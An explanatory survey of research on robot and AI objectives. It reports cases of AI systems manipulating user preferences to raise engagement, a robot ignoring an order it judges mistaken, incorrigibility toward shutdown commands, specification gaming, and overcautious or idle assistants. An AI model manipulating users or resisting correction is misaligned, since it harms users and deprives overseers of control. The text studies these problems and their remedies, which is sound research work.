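S is the set of world states and A the set of actions. Θ contains the cognitive states the person could be in, and there is a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each of them. The transition rule

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as the room.

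Each reward function also applies to actions taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Ingrid can object today to a robot dressing her next year, even though she may no longer mind by then. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every version of the person. In that case, the model doesn't determine which version should count.

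Their main example has a single world state, two cognitive states and two actions. A system can show a user conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The numbers are his ratings at each step:

| The user's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
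| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment:

$$U_{RT} = R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(a_{H-1})$$

Each term is his rating of that step's action in the cognitive state he is in at the time, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps the system plans for. The world state drops out because there is only one. If the user starts in his natural state, doing nothing earns 10 at every step, or 10H in total. Influencing him costs 100 at the first step, because he still hates it, and earns 100 at every later one:

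$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Over two steps, influencing the user yields a total of 0 and doing nothing yields 20. Over three steps, influence yields 100 and doing nothing yields 30, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. So from three steps onwards the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although his original self would rate the ten steps at −1,000. This can happen without anyone building manipulation into the objective, because changing the user is one way to raise the total.

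The sum puts both versions of the user on a single scale, but nothing fixes a common unit between them, just as with Ingrid's utility and her neighbour's. So it isn't obvious that a believer's 100 cancels out his earlier self's −100. A system that adds up clicks or ratings over time makes this comparison anyway. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement are implicitly optimising $U_{RT}$.

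Planning over a shorter period removes the incentive in this case but can create others. In another of their examples, a system that plans only one step ahead chooses a misleading headline because it earns a click. A system that plans further ahead avoids the headline because the reader would later lose trust.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which a robot and a person make soup together in a simulated kitchen. The person starts out enjoying only serving finished soups, but comes to enjoy whichever job they do more often. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so it can give three points of enjoyment to someone who loves handling onions and only one to someone who loves serving. A robot that maximises enjoyment as it occurs therefore has a reason to change the person's preference by blocking the plates until they give up and start on the onions.

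### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges the robot's behaviour. In the third column, the user starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Choice in the two-state example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Influence, from three steps on | Influence |
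| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence, even over one step | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Do nothing | Lock-in, sometimes influence |
| Natural shifts reward | At each moment, that of the person they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Do nothing | Inaction |
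| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Influence, and a disputed choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version's | Do nothing | Inaction |

The final-reward objective gives the system the most freedom of any objective to influence people, although asking them afterwards seems sensible because they often judge better with hindsight. In the two-state example, a user who has just become a believer rates the step that converted him at 100, while a user whom the system left alone rates that step at 10.

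Using only the person's initial preferences looks safer, since the robot gains nothing from making the person easier to please. One problem is *lock-in*. If the user is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will show him conspiracy theories at every step and convert him again if he returns to his natural state. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because by then he'll ask for more conspiracy theories. In the kitchen, a robot that optimizes for the person's initial love of serving has a reason to stop them from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case they come to like it.

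A system that serves a person's initial preferences can even end up changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

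Their own proposal starts from a test they call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π passes if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as a policy of doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by the person in state θ, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy dominates. It lets the robot influence the person's preferences only when every version of the person accepts the result.

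Suppose Ingrid needs three sessions of shoulder exercises and a robot could talk her into them. Before treatment, she rates each session at −10 and a working shoulder at 50, for a total of 20. Afterwards, she remembers the sessions as −2 each and rates the shoulder at 60, for a total of 54. Both totals are higher than 0, the value she gives to doing nothing before and after treatment, so the robot may persuade her. If she had rated each session at −20 before treatment, her total would have been −10 and the robot would have had to leave her alone, even though she would have been glad of the treatment afterwards.

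This protects her from a robot that would override her preferences for her own good, but the test lets every version of her veto a policy. Θ covers every state that some policy could bring about, so it includes versions of her that could exist only if the robot had manipulated her. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a robot she already relies on. If it stops halfway through dressing her, she isn't in the state she would have been in without it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the inaction policy is difficult to define and that it may often be the only policy that passes.

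### When influence is the point

Part of a physiotherapist's job is to change what a patient is willing to try. Teaching is similar, since a pupil often can't see the value of a subject until she knows some of it. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main thing educational assistants and therapy chatbots offer.

They show the difficulty by retelling the two-state example with the same numbers. A tired woman is scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her there. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she rates nudges at 100 and wants them even for times when she'll be tired. Many people who want the system to leave the first user alone will want the trainer to nudge this woman. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the states, probabilities and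 rewards must treat them the same.

Somebody therefore has to supply the information that the model leaves out. Andriella and colleagues suggest that a robot may influence a user if it does so openly, advances the user's own goals and lets the user knowingly refuse. These conditions distinguish a trainer she hired from a system that feeds someone conspiracy theories to keep him watching. They don't fully settle her case, because "her own goals" could mean the goals she has on the couch or the ones she has after a run.

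Knowing what she wants her preferences to become would help. If she told the trainer on Sunday to ignore her excuses on Monday, the trainer is following her instruction when it nudges her. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions rate actions and outcomes but not changes from one reward function to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose looking for the values behind a passing request, which would also help. Neither kind of knowledge would determine what Alice's assistant should do if she has sincerely stopped caring about her health.

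### What people do with the time a robot saves

A robot can change what someone does without trying to persuade them. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes a busy person who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, they may find time to make a vegetable omelette instead.

An evaluation based on recorded breakfasts will miss this. Suppose toast takes Ana two minutes, hash browns four and chopping vegetables eight, and the robot has time for two of these jobs. Judged against her recorded breakfasts, making the toast and hash browns saves her six minutes. Making the hash browns and chopping vegetables saves four, because the vegetables go to waste. But if she switches to omelettes and still wants the toast and hash browns, the first plan still saves six minutes and the second saves twelve.

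Patel and Chernova state the general result as

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi, H(\pi)) \ge V(\pi_{\text{off}}, H(\pi_{\text{off}}))$$

V is the value of what the person achieves minus a penalty for their effort. H(π) here stands for the goals they form in response to robot policy π, and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that performs best on the recorded goals. The inequality holds because $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is one of the policies on the left-hand side. It is strict when the person forms goals that another policy would serve better than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ does.

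They also tested robots that move objects in three simulated households without waiting for instructions. Two earlier methods had scored 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 at predicting recorded behaviour. Their scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002 when a language model simulated a user who could accept, undo or redirect each move. The robot using the second method made so many unwanted moves that the user had to perform about 2.6 times as many actions as with no robot.

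Patel and Chernova's own method groups actions into goals such as "cereal breakfast" and backs off from moves the user rejects. It saved the user 17.7 per cent of their actions. These results show that a robot can do well on recorded behaviour but fail once the user reacts to it. However, the simulated users couldn't form new goals, so the omelette example remains untested. Patel and Chernova think studying it properly would require observing real people over a long period.

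Ana's omelettes also show why a ban on all influence would be too strict. She may always have preferred omelettes but lacked the time, in which case the robot changed her circumstances and not her preferences. But suppose that after a few months she has become a keen cook who resents any help in the kitchen. Her preferences have developed differently than they would have without the robot, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence, so the constrained objective would have forbidden the robot to make the toast.

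### Which harms have people observed?

People don't always use the time they save for something better. If Ingrid saves twenty minutes on dressing, she might spend them at breakfast with a friend, or she might sit in her room and gradually lose the ability to dress herself.

Andriella and colleagues call the second possibility erosion of autonomy, a gradual loss of the ability, opportunity or motivation to decide and act for oneself, caused by personalised help. It can happen without coercion. If the robot underestimates Ingrid and fastens every button, she never gets to show that she can still do it, so her behaviour confirms the robot's model. Andriella and colleagues point out that standard evaluations can count this as success, because robots score well for anticipating needs and sparing effort. Researchers would have to measure independence and skill over time to detect the harm.

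One definition of manipulation is exploiting how people think or feel to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers. Manipulation can raise engagement, which is another reason to doubt that engagement is a good objective.

Evidence for these risks is uneven. Andriella and colleagues cite the case of an older care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal that many homes use to comfort people with dementia. They also cite studies suggesting that robots can sway people within a single session through emotional cues or social pressure, and a report that some older adults find imposed companion robots infantilising.

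Kubota and colleagues report that researchers have associated Paro with irritability, hallucinations and disinhibition in people with severe dementia, and with overstimulation in groups. Other studies they cite found that it reduced stress and anxiety. They also describe face-analysis software that was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but much less accurate for those with it, so a robot that relied on such software could misread pain or distress. These reports don't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of using a robot or its software at all.

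Many of the other concerns are still predictions. Researchers fear that people will lose skills and confidence if robots help them too much, though the evidence Andriella and colleagues give for this comes partly from other kinds of automation, such as software that makes learners passive. Kubota and colleagues worry that a robot that learns exactly what someone likes will become better company than other people, and that carers will leave that person alone with it for longer. They also worry about *dark patterns*, designs that trick users into doing things they don't want to. For example, a robot might use its friendly manner to get a person with dementia to buy its maker's products. These fears are plausible, given how social media companies have used personal data, but Kubota and colleagues describe dark patterns in robots as largely unexplored.

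A caregiver told Kubota and colleagues about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted only popsicles, more than ten a day. The popsicles made her happy but upset her stomach and disrupted her blood sugar. Caregivers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse. The researchers also consider having the robot explain why she can't have one now, or distract her, which a personalised robot might do especially well because it would know what else she likes. They acknowledge that these responses would protect her health by restricting her autonomy. In DR-MDP terms, the robot would be using its knowledge of her preferences to change them.

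Dementia care already has ways to consider both what a person wanted earlier and what they want now. For consent to care, Kubota and colleagues describe advance directives, in which people record their wishes while they still can, along with decisions by relatives and "ongoing consent", in which the robot would keep asking and treat signs of distress as withdrawing consent. They cite a proposal to combine a person's direct consent with the other two sources, advance directives and relatives' decisions. But if the woman once asked her family to keep her to her diet and now cries for a popsicle, someone still has to decide whether her earlier instruction or her present distress should count.

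## Can a robot do well enough without maximising?

The theorem on over-optimisation assumes a robot that takes its objective as given, maximises it fully and may change anything the objective leaves out. Researchers have looked for ways to drop each of these conditions. A robot can treat its objective as uncertain, stop short of the highest score, or avoid changing things the objective doesn't mention. Designers can also write goals that a range of outcomes will satisfy. These methods all work without a complete objective, but each requires something else that is hard to supply.

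### Reading the objective as evidence

Suppose an engineer tests a delivery robot in rooms with bare floors and writes a reward that deducts one point per second. Ana has spread drawings across her floor. The reward has no penalty for driving over paper, so a robot that maximises it drives over the drawings whenever that is quicker.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind:

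$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the written weights and $w^*$ the true ones. The trajectory ξ is what the robot does in the test rooms when it optimises the written weights, and φ(ξ) gives the trajectory's features. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate set of true weights.

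In a bare room, the weight on paper has no effect on behaviour. A designer who cared about paper could have written the same reward as one who didn't, so the written reward is no evidence either way. Suppose the robot considers three weights for driving over paper, all equally likely, and the direct route takes five seconds while the detour takes eight:

| True weight on driving over paper | Direct route | Detour |
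|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −8 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 |
| +10 | +5 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −8 |
| Worst case | −15 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives over the drawings, exactly as if it had no doubts, because the three weights average to zero. Uncertainty makes it careful only if the planning rule penalises uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore choose the trajectory with the best worst case,

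$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w}\; w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

and this robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world and left studies with people to future work. The designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target, but 5 per cent of each test map was lava. The cautious robot largely avoided lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava feature. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. It then had to infer the designer's intent from behaviour planned on those labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings. A robot that took the written reward literally also did worse with the classifier, because the classifier could label lava as a target. A home robot whose vision system recognises only wood, tile and carpet could mislabel Ana's drawings in the same way.

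The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid unexpected things that would help. If Ana had put newspaper down for the robot's muddy wheels, the robot would still go round it. The rule needs a reference point too, because changing a feature's zero point can change which option has the best worst case. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. In the grid world, using average behaviour in the training environment as the reference worked best.

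None of this helps if the true reward is missing from the set the robot considers. If the robot had considered only the weights 0 and +10, the worst case for the direct route would have been −5, and the robot would have driven over the drawings. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), allows any space of true rewards, as long as the robot has a prior over that space and can approximately update it. But updating can't recover a reward that has zero probability under the prior.

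### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write their shared objective as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

where θ is the person's goal, $s_t$ is the state at step t, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The reward depends on θ and not on the person's approval, so the robot gains nothing by looking helpful. It does gain by finding out what θ is.

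A simple case shows how this can make a robot careful without a worst-case rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options: act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person stop it. Suppose Ana's robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. The robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would gain 6 points and a 30 per cent chance that she would lose 10. Acting at once is worth 4.2 − 3 = 1.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Ana stops the robot whenever the papers matter, and only then, announcing the plan is worth 4.2.

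Announcing is still the best option if she makes the right call only 90 per cent of the time, since it is then worth 0.9 × 4.2 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.48. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that she wants the papers gone, acting is worth 5.84 and announcing 5.34. Her occasional mistakes would then lose more value than her judgement adds, so the robot throws the papers away without announcing it first.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, deferring to them is always at least as good as the robot's other options. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the plan turning out well and some to it turning out badly. The robot with the drawings could not learn more before choosing a route, so it gained nothing from its uncertainty until the planning rule penalised uncertainty. This robot gets information from Ana's decision in time to use it.

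Most earlier work solved assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house from a plan that only the person can see, and the number of possible goals exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant learns to act by using these predictions to search through possible moves.

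In a user study, each participant built the same house five times, first as practice and then, in random order, alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

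This is direct evidence that people find such an assistant useful, but it concerns software, not a physical robot. A misplaced block does no lasting damage, and the reward counts only blocks, so it doesn't matter how the assistant works. The network could also represent any arrangement of blocks on the grid, so the true goal was always among the candidates. Nobody can list every possible goal in Ana's home.

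### When the right answer is not on the list

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's weights from her orders and then does whatever those weights favour. Such a robot follows an order only if some set of weights it considers would make that order the best choice.

Suppose a robot can take three routes to Ana's desk and scores them on two features, speed and smoothness. The routes score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle route never beats both of the others, whatever weights the robot gives the features. Ana orders the robot to take the middle route because the cat sleeps beside the other two. The robot has no feature for cats, so it treats her order as a mistake and takes another route, however often she repeats it.

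In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, which is another reason to err towards too many features. A robot that uses the weights under which the person's orders are most probable should nearly always follow her first order. They therefore suggest that if such a robot is about to disobey that order, it probably lacks a feature and should obey. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed related cases in which errors in the set of possible rewards remove a robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command.

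Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because the robot only estimates which of its hypotheses is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) adds a check on whether any of them explains the person's behaviour well, and the robot uses the result to decide how to learn from that behaviour. The method ran on a robot arm with seven joints. If Ana pushes the arm in a way that no combination of cup angle, height and distance explains, the robot should not draw a confident conclusion about how much she cares about height. The check can detect that the hypotheses leave something out, but it can't identify the missing factor, which here is the cat.

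A robot can also be too confident when the right goal is on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants shape A, but the robot thinks the goal might be shape B. At one point, A requires a block at the side, while B allows a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone, so someone who wanted B would choose the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in A is b, then after a side placement it becomes

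$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With b = 0.25, this comes to only 0.4, and the robot completes B. It would also complete B if the person placed the block on top. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, the person can't stop it from building the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot treats a block at the side as evidence for A. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in tasks where every goal has an action that sets it apart. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still gives people more control over the result than the overconfident robot does. They tested it on a simple block-building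 task with a short list of goals, so their results don't show how well it would work for people at home.

### Picking from the better ordinary actions

A robot can instead keep its flawed objective and pursue it less hard. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing robot might accept any delivery that takes less than ten seconds. But throwing the mug also takes less than ten seconds, and the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable delivery the robot picks.

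Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of ordinary actions. A proxy ranks the actions, and a base distribution D gives the probability of each one in ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.1, the robot ranks ordinary deliveries by speed and draws one from the fastest tenth. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, suggests basing D on how likely a person would be to take each action. With this D, the robot would rarely throw a mug across a kitchen, because people rarely do.

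The bound on harm follows from how the robot draws its action. If an action a lies within the top fraction q, its probability is its ordinary probability divided by q, since the probabilities in that fraction have to add up to 1 again. An action below the cut-off has probability zero, and one that straddles it gets something in between. So for every action,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a harm that the proxy leaves out. The average harm from the quantiliser is

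$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

or at most 1/q times the average harm from ordinary behaviour. Nobody has to know what the harm is for this to hold.

Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely deliveries cracks the table. With q = 0.1, the robot picks at random from the fastest 100. Its chance of cracking the table is 1 in 100 if the harmful delivery is among them and zero otherwise, compared with 1 in 1,000 for ordinary behaviour. A robot that always takes the fastest delivery would crack the table every time if that delivery were the harmful one.

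The bound offers little protection against common harms. If ordinary deliveries scrape the table a fifth of the time, the fastest tenth could all scrape it. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, the simulated robot opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent of attempts before any reward training. Under the bound, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that used those attempts as its base distribution could still open the wrong drawer every time.

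The risk also adds up over repeated deliveries. At 1 in 100 per delivery, the chance of at least one cracked table in 100 deliveries is about 63 per cent. If harm takes several choices in a row and the robot quantilises each one separately, the factors multiply, so a harmful sequence of three can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Quantilising once over whole trajectories keeps the factor at 10, but the designer then needs to know how likely each trajectory is.

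To choose q, a designer has to weigh a better proxy score against a larger possible harm. Suppose the harm the proxy leaves out costs Ana 0.2 points per ordinary delivery on average. With invented proxy scores, the guarantees are:

| The robot draws from | Average proxy score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary deliveries | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| The top half | 12 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
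| The top tenth | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| The top hundredth | 15 | 20 | −5 |

The top tenth gives the best guarantee, but a designer who watches only the proxy score will see it keep rising as the fraction shrinks. *Embedded Agency* warns that shrinking the fraction will seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Recordings of a careful carer might provide one for Ingrid's dressing robot, although the robot's arms may not be able to move the way the carer's do.

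The guarantee also requires the omitted part of the reward to consist mostly of losses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it fails if hidden gains can be arbitrarily large, because they can offset hidden losses in the average. Suppose half of a carer's visits include a chat worth 10 points to Ingrid, and the other half are rushed and worth −10. The average hidden value is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But a robot that selects from the fastest tenth will probably choose only rushed visits. An informal account of the same analysis, *when to use quantilization*, concludes that in the fully unbounded case the only safe strategy is to imitate ordinary behaviour without selecting for anything.

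Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. The quantilisers achieved more of the true goal than a standard optimiser in all three. Compared with plain imitation, one quantiliser did substantially better at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball, even though pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The programs had to learn from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the quantiliser in the proof. The experiments involved no user, and no one appears to have published a test of a quantiliser on a physical robot that serves a person.

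### Leaving unmentioned things alone

In the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use for over-optimisation, the harm comes from a robot that sacrifices attributes its proxy leaves out. Their Proposition 2 shows what happens if the robot can't touch those attributes. Write a state as $(s_J, s_K)$, where $s_J$ holds the attributes in the proxy and $s_K$ the rest, and let $s^{(0)}$ be the starting state. Define the proxy as the person's utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values:

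$$\tilde U(s_J) = U\big(s_J,\, s_K^{(0)}\big)$$

For any state in which $s_K = s_K^{(0)}$, it follows that

$$U(s) = \tilde U(s_J)$$

The proof is a single substitution. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain for the person, however hard the robot optimises.

Under this rule, a robot that starts at (1, 1, 5, 5) in Ana's kitchen can still reach her best state, because the squares of its speed, thoroughness, quiet and familiar placement sum to 52 and the limit is 100. A robot that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) is already at the limit. It can't improve speed without giving up some quiet or placement, which the rule forbids, so its total score stays at 16. Ana would gladly have accepted a little more noise for a much faster robot.

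The proposition also assumes that the designer has the rest of the proxy right, including how Ana trades speed against thoroughness. And the robot has to keep constant a set of attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as presumably large and unknown. A designer who could list everything in the kitchen that matters to Ana would already have most of a complete objective. The list wouldn't need weights, but it would have to include the position of her glasses, the smell of the room, the half-finished crossword and anything else that matters to her, even if nobody had thought of it. The robot would also need a way to detect changes in each.

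Some researchers avoid the list by penalising change in general. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed measuring how far the likely states of the world differ from what they would have been if the AI system had never existed. A robot can apply this penalty without knowing what Ana values, but for the same reason the penalty can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Mopping the floor changes far more of the kitchen than losing a wedding ring down the drain. Any measure that ranks losing the ring as the bigger change has some of Ana's values built into it.

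The designer also has to decide what the robot should compare the world with to measure its impact. If the robot must keep the room as quiet as it was at nine o'clock, it has a reason to turn off the radio when Ben switches it on. Comparing with a world that has no robot removes that reason. But if a pan starts to boil over, doing nothing then counts as having no impact, because the pan would have boiled over without the robot too.

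Ana needs her robot to act when the milk is burning, and Ingrid is worse off if hers stops at the second sleeve to avoid doing the wrong thing. Unambiguous desirability, which requires every version of a person to prefer a policy to inaction, can also leave a robot idle. In the Minecraft research, Laidlaw and colleagues produced a passive assistant by accident. They first trained it with a standard algorithm, and because most blocks it placed early on were wrong and lost it points, it learned to build little or nothing. Such an assistant rarely does harm, but the simulated builder needed about as many actions with it as alone.

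Proposition 2 is purely theoretical. Krakovna and colleagues compared several impact penalties in 2018, but only in small grid worlds. It is unclear how much caution people would tolerate from a robot at home, and this probably depends on the job. Someone may be happy for a robot to leave an unfamiliar bottle alone but not for it to leave the floor unswept because a sock is on it.

### Goals that a range of outcomes can meet

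Software engineers met a similar problem long before household robots. Customers ask for systems that are "secure" or "easy to use", but no test settles whether a system is either. In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed a way to handle such requirements in *Representing and Using Nonfunctional Requirements*. Their approach treats them as *softgoals*, goals without a clear criterion for success. A design "satisfices" a softgoal, to use Simon's word, when there is enough evidence in its favour and little against it.

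For a mug-carrying robot, engineers might divide "considerate delivery" into three softgoals, which are being quiet, being prompt and protecting the table. They then link each design choice to the softgoals it helps or hurts. A rubber pad on the gripper makes delivery quieter, while a lower speed limit makes it quieter and safer for the table but less prompt. By following these links, engineers can label each softgoal as satisficed, denied or in conflict, and ask the customer about conflicts. The resulting diagram shows which wishes a design sacrifices and why, without setting numerical trade-offs between them. But it gives no numerical guarantee. People also judge what helps at design time, and the robot can't use the diagram to check whether it is being considerate during a delivery.

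RELAX, a requirements language that Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a step towards something a machine can check. It is meant for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while running. Engineers separate requirements that must always hold from those the system may meet only partly when conditions are poor. They word the second kind with phrases such as "as close as possible to" or "as few as possible". They also state which conditions are uncertain, what the system can monitor, and how the readings relate to those conditions. If a robot uses a microphone reading as a proxy for Ana's peace and quiet, the engineers therefore have to write that down.

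The meaning of these phrases comes from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. An engineer could grade "as quiet as possible" for a delivery with a noise level of x decibels as

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & x\le 35\\[2pt] \dfrac{65-x}{30} & 35<x<65\\[2pt] 0 & x\ge 65\end{cases}$$

A delivery at 41 decibels then meets the requirement with a grade of 0.8, and one at 50 decibels with a grade of 0.5. If the robot may accept only deliveries with a grade of at least 0.6, none will be louder than 47 decibels, as long as the microphone is accurate and the robot predicts its own noise correctly. If no delivery qualifies, perhaps because the motor is worn, the robot can still choose the quietest one and report its grade.

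The grades largely bring the proxy back. Ana may find a scrape at 40 decibels worse than a hum at 50, and somebody chose the thresholds of 35 and 65 without asking her. If the robot adds up its grades for noise, speed and care and maximises the total, it is using a weighted sum again, with curved features. "As quiet as possible" is also risky if an engineer takes it literally, because unless the grade stops rising at some level, the robot would creep across the room to save the last decibel.

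This still differs from the usual reward in two ways. Below 35 decibels, the robot gains nothing from being quieter, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything else for silence. Fuzzy logic also usually combines requirements by taking the lowest grade. Suppose a quick delivery scores 1 for speed and 0.3 for quiet, and a gentler one scores 0.6 for both. Adding the grades favours the quick delivery, 1.3 to 1.2, but taking the lowest grade favours the gentler one, 0.6 to 0.3. Under the lowest-grade rule, no amount of speed makes up for the noise. That suits Ana on most days, but not when she is late for her train.

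*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to robots that set their own goals as they explore. Several different end states can satisfy what a user wants, such as one kind of fruit in each container. Likewise, a "sufficiently charged" battery can meet a robot's need for power, even if it isn't full. The framework is conceptual and leaves open how a robot would learn which states a particular person finds acceptable.

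Tolerance still doesn't protect preferences that nobody wrote down. Suppose Ana's robot must score at least 5 for both speed and thoroughness in her kitchen. It meets both targets at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is worth 20 to her, and also at (5, 5, 0, 0), which is worth 10. Leaving unmentioned things alone can help. If the robot starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and makes the smallest overall change that reaches both targets, measured as straight-line distance, it ends at (5, 5, 5, 5).

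The targets don't have to be exactly right either. With both set to t, the smallest change leads to a utility of

$$2t + 2\sqrt{50-t^2}$$

which is 18.8 for t = 3, 20 for t = 5 and 16 for t = 7. Any target from 1 to 7 leaves Ana at least as well off as she was at the start. The robot gives up some quiet, which Proposition 2 would have forbidden, but only as much as the targets require. To do this it has to detect changes in quiet and placement, though it doesn't need to know what they are worth to her. The calculation also depends on the convenient shape of this invented kitchen. RELAX's original example was a smart home for an older woman, with a fridge that should read as many food packages as possible, but it was a worked illustration and not a trial with residents. Whether a person would be content with a robot that aims for good enough and disturbs little else is something that an experiment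 in real homes could find out.

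## How can the person keep correcting the objective?

A designer who leaves something out of a robot's objective can still rely on the person to notice the result and change the objective while the robot works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add such corrections to their model of over-optimisation and work out when the corrections leave the person better off.

### What regular updates guarantee

In the extended model, the person checks what has happened so far every δ units of time, then sends the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. Each proxy can still include only J of the L attributes she cares about, but she can pick different ones each time.

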